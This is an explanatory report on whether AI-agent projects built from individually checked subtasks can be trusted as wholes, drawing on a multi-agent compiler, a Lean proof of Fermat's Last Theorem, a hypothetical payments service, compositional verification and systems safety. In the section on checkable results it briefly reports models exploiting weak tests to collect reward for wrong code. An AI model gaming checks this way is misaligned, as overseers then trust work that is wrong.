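# When Every Subtask of an AI Project Can Be Checked but the Whole Cannot

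## The claim that checked steps make a trustworthy whole

Companies and researchers now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems projects that are too large for a single attempt, such as a compiler, a long mathematical proof or a year's worth of changes to a commercial product. These systems are usually agents, which are language models that run programs, edit files and act on the results without a person directing each step. A group of agents divides a project into subtasks, each of which one agent completes separately. A test, a proof checker or a reviewer then accepts or rejects each piece, but these per-step checks do not assess the whole, meaning the finished system, proof or body of research. Some people think the whole can be trusted if every piece has been accepted. Others argue that the whole has qualities that none of its pieces has, so checks on the pieces miss them.

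### What makes a result checkable

A result is checkable when some procedure can tell whether it is good without relying on the word of whoever produced it. This is useful when checking takes far less work than producing. A Sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to confirm. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects examples of this kind and of the reverse. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, though it would take years to learn whether the diet is healthy. Preparation can make checking easier. Once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, judging another attempt takes almost no work.

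Checkability matters because developers can use the checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever received a high one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, named the version in which a program computes the reward "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The program compares the model's answer with a known one or tests whether it meets a stated constraint. A correct answer receives a fixed reward and any other answer receives zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward over the training problems and the answers the model tends to give. For code, the program runs a suite of tests instead of comparing the answer with a known one. *RLVE* (2025) pairs each verifier with a program that generates an unlimited supply of new problems. Its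 Sudoku verifier tests a grid against the rules of the puzzle, since more than one solution may be right.

Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. Andrej Karpathy reaches much the same view in *Verifiability*, where he argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. He uses this to explain why progress is "jagged", with mathematics and code advancing quickly while creative and strategic work lags. He writes that skill at the lagging tasks has to come from imitation or lucky generalization.

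Whether work can be checked depends on its form as much as on its subject. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) counts long written proofs as less verifiable because a program cannot match them against a stored answer. But a proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, is fully checkable, since Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Checks also vary in quality. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model, which is true of arithmetic but too generous for code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model may exploit weak test cases and collect the reward for a wrong program. This is a false acceptance, in which the check passes a result that is wrong by the check's own standard.

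### Projects built from checked pieces

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of a model made by Anthropic, Carlini's employer, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each copy claimed a subtask by putting a text file in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other copies' changes and deleted the file. After nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, they had written 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

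A larger case came from mathematics in September, when Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took its Claude agents 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Members of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, built the platform for the run. It held one tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, so agents could work on many branches in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had repeated the proof with general-purpose tools and a shared database. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that the repeat took 28.7 hours, though it started from 60 statements and 47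 auxiliary results that Anthropic supplied. For the hardest part, according to iXBT, about 750 agents built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and no result counted until Lean had accepted it.

Ordinary software work is moving the same way. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in 一色 (2026), *「ソフトウェアファクトリー」とは結局何か*, a Japanese trade-press article on automated "software factories".

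### A payments service in 200 tickets

A hypothetical company wants a service that charges customers' cards, records each payment, issues refunds and pays the shops that use it. Its staff write 200 tickets, each a short request for one change, and AI agents do the rest. An agent takes a ticket, writes the code and its tests, and adds the code to the service once the tests pass.

Much of this already happens in practice. *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, from the security company Abnormal, follows one ticket through the company's system. A support engineer reported a fault in a customer's dashboard at 08:48. An agent later wrote the fix in under eight minutes, changing two files and adding seven tests, all of which passed. Two engineers approved the change, and it was live that afternoon. Abnormal's tickets are mostly repairs to an existing product, so they are weaker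 evidence about building one from scratch. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk in which Brian Yang of OpenAI described building ChatGPT's advertising product with agents, layers of tests and no human-written code.

Three kinds of test come up repeatedly in this report. A unit test runs one small part alone on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. For example, the refund function, given a payment of 30 euros and a refund of 10, must return 20. A regression test is one that developers keep from earlier work and rerun to check that a later change has not broken anything. Near the end of the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini made these tests rerun automatically before the agents could add code. An end-to-end test runs the assembled system through the same entry points its users would use. For the payments service, a script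 would fill a basket, pay with a test card and check what the bank and the shop recorded.

These kinds overlap with per-step checks, which helps the optimists. If the company keeps every ticket's tests, the code for ticket 200 must also pass the tests from the 199 tickets before it, and those tests run on a nearly complete service. The pieces can therefore still be run together even when each ticket has its own tests.

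### The optimistic argument and the objection to it

The case for trusting such a project rests on three premises.

1. Competence: AI systems are at their best on work whose results a machine can check.
2. Splitting: people or agents can divide a large project into pieces of that kind.
3. Trust: if every piece passes its check, the whole deserves trust.

It follows that people can rely on very large AI-built projects without fully understanding them. Wei and Karpathy explicitly defend the competence premise. The compiler and the Fermat proof are evidence for the splitting premise. People often assume the trust premise without stating it. Carlini warns that people who let agents work unsupervised can easily mistake passing tests for finished work, and that the work is seldom finished at that point.

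Some work is hard to split into separate tasks. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of two tasks that both settle the same undecided data model. Carlini's agents stalled on Linux because compiling it was one giant task, so each agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. He got them working again by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different set of files. This division worked, but some pairs of files then failed together although each worked without the other.

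That last finding bears on trust, which is the subject of the main objection. A critic can grant that AI is good at checkable work, that projects divide well enough, and even that no per-step check ever makes a mistake. The last is a large concession, because if each of 200 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false acceptance, the chance of at least one wrong piece in the service would be about 87%. She would still object that perfect checks on the pieces leave three things out.

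Some properties, such as safety or response time under heavy traffic, belong only to the assembled system. Suppose one ticket in the payments service reads "if the bank does not answer within five seconds, send the charge again", and its test uses a simulated bank that ignores the first request and accepts the second. Another ticket reads "pass every charge request on to the bank", and its test confirms that the request arrives. Both tickets are done correctly and pass their tests. But a real bank sometimes takes the money and is slow to confirm, and then the customer pays twice. The mistake is to assume that evidence about components, plus tests of a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the system. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating AI agents, describes this assumption as classical and as unsafe for agents,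 whose failures often arise from the way planner, memory, tools and users work together. This is the survey's own synthesis rather than a count from the papers, and it concerns products that contain agents, whereas a payments service written by agents might not contain any.

Checks on individual steps also miss architecture, which is how a system is divided into parts and the decisions that are hard to reverse once other work depends on them. If an early ticket stores every amount as a bare number with no currency, a hundred later tickets can build on that choice and pass. The company discovers the problem when it starts selling abroad. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the agent-built compiler, and Simon Willison took from the review that such tools automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Even the Fermat proof shows this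 gap. The repeat run produced a proof one seventh as long as its predecessor, and Lean accepted both. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so a preference for the shorter one has to rest on other grounds.

The last thing the checks leave out is the project's direction. Someone chose to build a payments service rather than rent one, and someone will decide when it is good enough to stop. No ticket has a test for either choice. In the Fermat project, according to Anthropic's technical report, humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, but that line determined what the rest of the work had to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, praised the achievement but also said, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that it tells us nothing about mathematics.

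The trust premise still holds in some cases. Logical validity is compositional, meaning that the whole must have it if every part has it and stated rules join the parts, so the optimists are right about the correctness of a Lean proof. The objection applies where the property people care about does not carry over from the parts to the whole.

### Three readings of "unverifiable"

Critics often conclude that the whole is "unverifiable", and the word can carry claims of very different strength.

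The objection may mean only that the per-step checks do not cover the quality in question. A critic of the payments service can establish this just by reading the tests and seeing that none involves a slow bank. The general reason, according to Alperen Keles, is that a machine checks the facts somebody chose to state, and two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system. Some gap of this sort probably exists in every project of any size. But the company can write the missing end-to-end test in an afternoon. Taken this way, the objection defeats the trust premise as stated, but a few more tests might repair it.

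"Unverifiable" may also mean that checking takes too much money or time. A test under load needs hired machines and simulated traffic, a security audit needs weeks of an expert's time, and the quality of an architecture becomes clear only after a year or more, when people try to change it. The critic should estimate this effort, because it matters only relative to the effort of building the system and the damage a failure would do. Wei offers a counterexample that favors the optimists. He says that writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team many years, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works properly. A layperson can see that photographs load, but can't tell in a few minutes whether the site leaks private messages or would survive ten times the visitors. One purchase wouldn't reveal the double charge either if the bank responded promptly. The example also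 gives the trust premise little support, since someone who can easily check the whole doesn't need to infer its quality from the pieces.

In practice, the main limit may be the effort that checking takes. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) say in *Research with AI Agents* that verification is the bottleneck in AI-assisted research, because agents produce text and code far faster than people can review them. Software engineers report something similar. According to 一色, Addy Osmani of Anthropic holds that a team can give its agents autonomy only as far as it can verify their work reliably and with little effort. Both are practitioners' observations, and neither is based on measurements of how much effort checking takes compared with building.

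In the strongest sense, a whole that cannot be checked is one that no procedure could check, however expensive. This is hard to establish, since it requires ruling out every check, including those nobody has yet devised. System-level properties are unlikely to be uncheckable in this sense. Engineers can simulate a slow bank, measure response times and, for some designs, prove that a given failure cannot occur. A company could compare two rival architectures by building both and maintaining them for years, though the expense would be ruinous. Whether the project is heading in the right direction is more likely to be uncheckable. Lotz and Wenzel maintain that predefined criteria cannot determine how much a research problem matters to patients, the field or society. But they leave the question to expert judgement, and later events can show that some of those judgements were poor. There may never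 be an agreed standard, because two competent people can share all the evidence about the payments service and still differ on whether it was worth building. They could differ in the same way over a service written entirely by hand.

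## Which properties carry over from parts to whole

Two correct tickets produced the double charge in the payments service, whereas correct lemmas that fit together always produce a correct proof. The difference lies in the property at stake. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call a property compositional if it passes from every agent in a group to the group, and the same definition fits any kind of part. Write A ⊕ B for the system that comes from joining A and B in some stated way. A property P is compositional for that way of joining if, for every A and B,

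P(A) and P(B) together imply P(A ⊕ B).

A property that meets this condition carries over to a whole of any size, because a developer can join two parts, add a third to the result, and continue up to ticket 200. A single pair of parts that fails it rules the property out. For example, containing only Python code carries over, but being shorter than 1,000 lines does not, because two 600-line parts make 1,200 lines.

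Whether a property carries over depends on how the parts are joined as well as on the property. Two money transfers that each finish when run alone will also finish when run one after the other, but they can block each other forever if they run at the same time. To check the joint, a program can match the two sides mechanically for some properties, while for others somebody must prove that the parts' contracts fit together or add up the losses from the parts. Some properties of the whole cannot be established by checking each part for the same property, however thoroughly.

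### Types and checked proofs

A type is the set of values that a variable may hold. Suppose one function in the payments service converts an amount in euros to a whole number of cents, and another takes a whole number of cents and adds a fee. The compiler checks separately that each function turns an input of the right type into an output of the right type. To join them, it only has to compare the first function's output type with the second's input type. They match, so the pair is type-correct, and nobody has to look inside either function again. According to *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a good type system guarantees that a well-typed program never gets stuck and that each step leaves it well typed, which together cover a run of any length.

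Type correctness is a weak property, though. The fee function could add the fee twice and still have the right type. An invariant is a statement that stays true in every state a system reaches, and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, calls type correctness the simplest kind. His example is a clock that shows only the hour, so its invariant is that the hour is a number from 1 to 12. Lamport still needs this invariant to prove that two rules for the next hour agree. One rule takes the remainder of the hour divided by 12 and adds 1, and the other goes back to 1 after 12 and otherwise adds 1. A first proof treats them as equivalent, but if the hour were 25, the first rule would give 2 and the second 26, so the proof works only after Lamport has shown that the hour stays in its range.

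A proof assistant such as Lean would reject the faulty version, which is a large part of why proofs compose so well. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B and A also implies C, then A implies both. Lean lets one lemma feed another only when the first lemma's conclusion supplies exactly what the second requires. Using a theorem requires only its statement, which is why the Fermat agents could work in parallel. But the statements are guaranteed true only as written, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that code may verify against a specification too weak to capture the intended behavior.

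### Contracts between modules

Most useful properties of a module depend on what its neighbors do, so computer scientists use contracts. *Open Systems in TLA*, a paper on Lamport's logic for describing systems, defines the idea as a guarantee that a system satisfies only as long as its environment satisfies an assumption.

Wu and colleagues built a small example, a hash map (a lookup table that spreads its entries over numbered buckets) written partly in C and partly in a language modeled on Rust. A function on the Rust-like side divides a key by the number of buckets and returns the remainder, which the C side uses as a position in an array of ten buckets. C does not stop a program from reading past the end of an array, so a remainder of 10 or more would be dangerous. The function guarantees a result smaller than the number of buckets, provided that number is not zero.

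1. The C module always passes the number 10.
2. Ten is not zero, so the function's assumption holds.
3. The function therefore returns a number below 10.
4. The C module therefore reads one of the ten buckets that exist.

Each step uses either the code of one module or the contract of the other, never the code of both. The ticket behind the double charge rested on the assumption that a repeated request would charge the customer only once. The other ticket's guarantee was only that every request would reach the bank, which does not imply that assumption. If the agents had written down the assumption and the guarantee, a reviewer could have seen the gap by comparing two sentences, without simulating a slow bank.

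The argument about the buckets has a starting point, because the C module passes the number 10 whatever the other module does. Combining guarantees is harder when each depends on the other. Suppose the refund module guarantees that it never requests more than the balance left on a payment (R), assuming that the ledger never shows a negative balance. The ledger guarantees that it never shows a negative balance (L), assuming that no refund request exceeds the balance left. Checking the modules establishes that L implies R and R implies L. This doesn't prove that either guarantee holds, because both implications are also true if R and L are both false.

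Lamport gives the same warning for the general rule. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ describe what the two modules actually do, Σ₁ and Σ₂ the guarantees they should meet, and E₁ and E₂ what each assumes about its surroundings. The rule that people would like to use has four premises:

- Σ₁ and Σ₂ together imply E₁
- Λ₁ and E₁ together imply Σ₁
- Σ₁ and Σ₂ together imply E₂
- Λ₂ and E₂ together imply Σ₂

Under this rule, Λ₁ and Λ₂ together imply Σ₁ and Σ₂. The rule is attractive because the guarantees are usually much simpler than the code, so nobody has to reason about all the code at once. But it is invalid as it stands. If both Λs are true and everything else is false, every premise holds automatically because it starts from something false, while the conclusion fails because its first part is true and its second part is false.

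Adding time can repair this, by having each contract say that if the other module has kept its side up to now, this module keeps its own side through the next step. The refund case then works by induction, provided the ledger handles one request at a time. At the start the balance is 30 euros and there are no requests, so both guarantees hold. Suppose they have held up to some moment. If the refund module acts next, the balance it reads is not negative, so its request fits within the balance. If the ledger acts next, the request it handles fits within the balance, so the balance stays at zero or above. Since neither module can be the first to fail, neither fails.

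According to Lamport, the rule is valid, roughly, when all the properties are safety properties and each module's guarantee concerns different variables from its assumptions. A safety property says that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment, which the induction needs. The induction fails for a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. Suppose the ledger must eventually record a payment once the bank module confirms it, and the bank module must eventually confirm the payment once the ledger records it. Both modules can then wait forever without violating either contract. *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), by Lamport and Martín Abadi, gives the exact conditions and a more complicated rule that covers liveness.

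Contracts can also clash for simpler reasons. Hillel Wayne's *Why Specifications Don't Compose* gives an example with two blinking lights. Joining their specifications with "and" forces the lights to switch together, so a system that starts with both on can never reach a state with one on and one off. Joining them with "or" makes one of the starting conditions optional, which is also wrong. Lamport meets a similar problem when he puts his clock in a railway station. A specification that moves the hour forward at every step would prevent a signal from turning green between hour changes, so he also allows steps in which the hour stays the same. *Re:Form* (2025), which assembles small programs into larger ones to test language models, notes that the specification of an assembled program has to cover global constraints and the overlap between the inputs its parts accept. If one function accepts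 refunds up to 10,000 euros and another accepts only whole euros, the pair accepts only whole-euro refunds up to 10,000.

All this requires someone to write the contracts, which software teams seldom do, but language models might do it for them. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tests NLForge, a tool that uses model-written summaries of program functions to look for memory errors piece by piece. Compared with a baseline that did not split the analysis, NLForge reduced false alarms on 1,711 test cases from 153 to 96 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 307 to 183 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but increased them from 63 to 137 with a smaller Qwen model. With Gemini, it also missed 25 real errors, while the baseline missed 4. The results are marked as unfinished, so the exact figures may change. The paper also warns that if a summary leaves out a condition, reasoning from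 it can amplify the mistake instead of correcting it, and this warning is probably more durable than the figures.

### Losses that add up

Some guarantees weaken every time a part joins, but by an amount that people can calculate. Differential privacy is the standard example. It limits how much published statistics can reveal about one person. A procedure M that adds random noise to its results is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's records and any set S of possible results,

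Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose the payments company publishes a sales report with ε = 0.1. Adding or removing one customer then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. If a second report uses fresh noise, the probability of a given pair of results is the product of the two probabilities, so the factors multiply and the values of ε add. Ten such reports have a total ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. With 200 reports, one for each ticket, the total is 20 and the factor is about 485 million, which protects nobody in practice, even though every report passes its own privacy check. But the company can add up the values of ε in advance, so it can set a budget of 1 and refuse the eleventh report.

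The privacy losses of separate reports can be added this way only if each report uses newly drawn random noise. If one report gives total sales plus a random number, and another gives total sales without a certain customer plus the same random number, subtracting the second from the first reveals exactly what that customer spent.

The risk of false acceptance adds up in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 subtasks have passed their checks, but each result still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one defect is about 63%. For n subtasks that each have a chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one defect is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. To reduce that chance to 1% for 1,000 subtasks, p would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredfold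 improvement.

The 0.1% here is the share of accepted results that are wrong, which depends on the agents as well as the check. If agents get one subtask in ten wrong, and the check passes every right result and 1% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 900 right results and one wrong one, an error rate of about 0.11%. If the agents got only one subtask in a hundred wrong, the same check would leave about a tenth as many errors.

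Errors on a real project are unlikely to be independent, particularly when copies of one model write all the code and all the tests. Dependence doesn't change the average number of defects, which stays at np (1 in this example), but it can greatly change their spread. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agents share a misreading that makes a random 100 of the 1,000 subtasks wrong, and there are no errors otherwise. Each subtask still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the chance of any defect at all is now 1% instead of 63%, and any defects come a hundred at a time. This is an improvement for a proof, since one wrong step is enough to spoil it. It may be worse for the payments service, because the company can probably tolerate one badly formatted receipt but not a hundred wrong currency conversions.

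If each of n subtasks has a probability p of containing a defect, the chance of at least one defect is at most np, however the defects are correlated. For 200 subtasks at 0.1% each, that limit is 20%, compared with about 18% if the defects are independent. Correlation does more harm when people apply several checks to the same result. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, they still miss 10%. Correlated evidence causes the same problem in research.

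### Deadlock, leaks and fairness

Other properties can hold for each part but not for the whole. Engineers have seen this in accidents where no part failed, and it can happen in software with just two money transfers. Each transfer locks the payer's account and then the recipient's, so that no other program can change them midway, then moves the money and releases both locks. Either transfer would finish if run alone, but if Ana pays Ben at the same moment as Ben pays Ana, each transfer can lock its payer's account and then wait forever for the other to release its lock.

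1. Ana's transfer locks Ana's account.
2. Ben's transfer locks Ben's account.
3. Ana's transfer asks for Ben's account and waits.
4. Ben's transfer asks for Ana's account and waits.

Neither transfer releases what it holds, so both wait forever in a deadlock. Each transfer is correct alone, and they may be the same function with the names swapped. In the notation of the definition, A and B are each certain to finish, but A ⊕ B, which runs them at the same time, is not. A test suite that runs transfers one after another will never find the problem.

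A simple remedy is to make every transfer lock the lower-numbered account first. Suppose some transfers were still waiting for each other in a circle, and take the highest-numbered account that any of them holds. Its holder must be waiting for a higher-numbered account held by another transfer in the circle, which is a contradiction. A reviewer can check on one ticket that a transfer locks its accounts in ascending order, and this property carries over to the whole system when every transfer has it. Deadlock-freedom does not carry over by itself, but it follows from this stronger rule. Someone had to consider all the transfers together to choose the rule, and an agent working on one ticket has no reason to do that.

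Information-flow security, which concerns what an observer can learn about secret data, also fails to carry over from parts to whole. Suppose one module adds a random digit to a secret digit and writes the last digit of the sum to a log, while another writes the random digit to a debugging file. Each file alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who reads both can subtract to recover it.

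To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and runs instructions early. If the guess is wrong, it undoes the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can read secrets from them. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program that leaks only if the processor makes two kinds of wrong guess together, one about a branch in the program and one about whether a memory write and a later read use the same address. Analysts who model either kind of guess alone cannot find the leak. Fabian and colleagues therefore describe each guessing mechanism separately and combine the descriptions, rather than the results of checking each one. This gives 18 joint descriptions, and they use their tool, Spectector, to check the program against them. A program that is secure under a joint description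 is secure under each description in it, but the reverse does not hold.

A system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose the payments company accepts a shop only if it passes both an identity check and a credit check, and fairness means that shops from the north and the south have equal acceptance rates. Each check passes half the shops in each region, so each is fair. But in the north the same shops pass both checks, while in the south every shop that passes one fails the other. The company therefore accepts half of the northern shops and none of the southern ones. This can't be predicted from the pass rates alone, because it depends on which shops pass each check. Other definitions of fairness would need their own analysis.

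### Spera's theorem

The best-known recent claim of this kind about AI agents is in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026). The paper describes an agent by its set of capabilities and adds rules by which some capabilities make others possible. A rule may need several capabilities at once. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules to A until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

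The proof works with any three capabilities. Suppose u₁ is reading customers' card numbers, u₂ is sending email outside the company, and f is sending card numbers to an outsider. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can reach nothing more, so it is safe. If an agent with u₁ cooperates with an agent with u₂, their joint set is {u₁, u₂}, its closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, and the pair is unsafe. Safety in this sense is therefore not compositional. Spera adds that a rule with several preconditions is essential. If every rule needed only one capability, anything the pair could reach, one of them could already reach alone.

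The definition of a compositional property covers every A and B, so this one small counterexample is enough to prove the theorem. But the theorem establishes little that was in doubt. The rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f is a premise, and it follows that checking each agent alone for f will miss the dangerous combination. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known how privileges combine, and claims novelty for the setting of AI agents.

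He goes further and says that no improvement to the components can repair the failure. But as with the locks, a stronger condition on each part can carry over to the whole. If the company denies u₁ to every agent, no group of agents can reach f. This rule also stops agents from reading card numbers for good reasons, but it is a counterexample to his general claim. The theorem does show that it is not enough to check each agent only for the forbidden result and then let the agents cooperate freely.

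It also does not show that the whole is hard to check. In Spera's model, a company can pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the pool in time proportional to the size of the rule set. He also proves that a group is unsafe exactly if its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, which is a dangerous combination that becomes harmless if any one capability is removed. He classifies deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe as computationally hard. That seems wrong, because one can quickly compute the closure of the set and then the closure with each capability removed in turn. The hard part in practice would be writing down all the rules, and the company may learn that one is missing only after an incident.

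Another of Spera's results, that each added capability brings diminishing gains, fails on the theorem's own example. Adding u₁ or u₂ alone to an empty set gains one capability, but adding both gains three. The main theorem does not depend on this result, but his guarantee for choosing new capabilities one at a time does.

There is little evidence on how often such combinations occur. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier capabilities together. An automatic rule did much of the labeling, humans checked a tenth of the sample, and replications on two more benchmarks were still pending. Most of these steps are harmless. Booking a flight, for instance, needs both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that joint preconditions are common but doesn't estimate how many lead to something forbidden.

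Franco and Gershenson reach the same conclusion about groups, and add a more general obstacle that affects a single agent. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program p on its input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe on an input exactly when p finishes on it. No algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will finish (the halting problem), so no algorithm can predict for every agent and input whether the agent will do something dangerous. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a procedure exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the agent. The halting result comes closer than Spera's theorem to "unverifiable" in the strongest sense, but it rules out only a method that works for all agents, and a developer just needs an answer for hers. If her agent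 has no tool that could run anything like q, the answer may be easy to find.

### Lamport's case against composing proofs

In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, Lamport argued against checking a large system by proving something about each component and then combining the results. He has no objection to splitting a proof into steps, since every mathematical proof does that, but he objects to splitting it along the system's components.

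Lamport makes his case by trying to prove a system correct module by module. Proving each module's guarantee in isolation works only when the modules do not communicate, because no real module behaves correctly if its surroundings may do anything. So each module needs an assumption about the other, which leads to the four-premise rule. Even where that rule is valid, Lamport says, the prover does the same steps as in a direct proof about the whole, arranged differently. She must also invent the assumptions, check the rule's conditions and perhaps deal with liveness. In a note on *Composition*, he gives the example of mutual exclusion, the requirement that only one process at a time may use a resource. The designer finds an invariant of the whole system and shows that each process's actions preserve it, rather than designing the processes separately and hoping that they exclude one another.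 The rule about locking accounts in ascending order came about in much the same way.

Lamport also offers two laws about how proofs grow, based on experience without data. The length of a proof is proportional to the length of the detailed system description times the length of the invariant, and the length of the invariant is proportional to that of the description. Proof length therefore grows with the square of the description's length. He expects the proof for a new computer's protocol, whose description takes 1,900 lines, to be about 1,500 times as long as the proof for an algorithm described in 50 lines.

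That law also supports the other side. Ten modules of 190 lines would need ten proofs, each a hundredth as long as the proof for 1,900 lines, so the total would be a tenth as long. This saving requires that each module's proof can rely on short contracts and ignore the other modules' details. Lamport's experience was with concurrent algorithms, where the invariant tends to involve every process at once, so the saving disappears. Which side is right therefore depends largely on how narrow a system's interfaces are.

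He allows two exceptions. Splitting by component is worthwhile when a computer does most of the extra work, for instance by exhaustively examining modules that are small enough. It is also unavoidable when people want to reuse a component in several systems, because there is no single whole to reason about. In 1997 he thought this second case was unlikely to be a practical concern within 15 years.

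Both exceptions apply to the setting that Wu and colleagues study. Programs increasingly mix modules in safe languages such as Rust with modules in C, and different tools suit different languages. Wu and colleagues call a program safe if it never reaches undefined behavior, such as an invalid memory access or a division by zero. Their central theorem covers two modules, one that meets interface Q if the functions it calls meet interface P, and another that meets P if the functions it calls meet Q. When the two modules are linked, the resulting program meets both interfaces.

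This looks like the circular argument that failed, and in the hash map the C module does call the Rust-like module, which calls back into C. The new argument succeeds because each module has its own invariant that must hold at every step, so if anything went wrong, there would be a first step at which it did. The proof tracks which module called which and applies the invariant of whichever is running. Wu and colleagues checked the whole development in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and extended the result to the machine-level code that a verified compiler produces.

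They also found that compiling a program with no memory errors can introduce them if the program has other kinds of errors. For example, a C program that divides by zero and then writes to memory through an uninitialized pointer has no memory error, because it crashes at the division. But C leaves the result of dividing by zero undefined, so an optimizing compiler may drop the division, and the compiled program then performs the bad write. For the Rust-like module, Wu and colleagues first prove that memory errors are the only errors left, and then use a check inside the compiler to exclude those.

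The reply is convincing, but it covers only crashes and undefined behavior in modules with explicit contracts. A hash map is a small demonstration, and the theorem would not prevent the deadlock between Ana and Ben. The reply still weakens Lamport's practical objection, since a machine can now confirm that the conditions of the composition rule hold.

AI may weaken the objection further by doing the extra work. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of verification tasks from systems software written in Rust, models using the same agent setup solved between 17% and 94% of the tasks. But they did worse on the 460 tasks whose original proofs used helper lemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71% to 57%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 92% to 87%. Writing a helper lemma is similar to writing a contract, since both require finding an intermediate statement that makes the rest of the proof possible. The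 stronger model lost less, so the gap may close as models improve. It is less clear whether models will find the right statement when it concerns two modules and they have seen only one.

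## Faults between working parts in systems engineering

Long before anyone gave a project to AI agents, engineers who build aircraft, missiles and chemical plants had to deal with systems that fail even though their parts work. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the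 contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The relief valve, the sensor and the software all worked as specified, so a per-step check would have correctly passed each of them. More reliable parts would not have helped, since none had failed.

### Safety and reliability

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a system, while reliability is a property of its parts. She defines a part's reliability as the probability that it will behave as specified, over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but in her view calling the valve safe means nothing unless the claim includes the plant around it.

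As the reactor shows, reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. Leveson also holds that a system can stay safe when a part is unreliable. If the reactor's cooling valve had stuck fully open, the plant might have lost a batch, but nobody would have been in danger. People are parts of a system too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that operators have prevented accidents by ignoring prescribed procedures, and that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to the 1979 accident by following theirs. Safety and reliability can even conflict. A navy could make aircraft carrier landings safer by allowing them only in perfect weather, but the carrier would then be a less reliable place to train pilots for war.

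Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that arises when a system's parts interact in a particular environment. She does not use the term, as some philosophers do, for properties that nobody could derive from the parts. Anyone who had the reactor's drawings and the rule about freezing the controls could have predicted the accident just by considering the catalyst, the water and the rule together.

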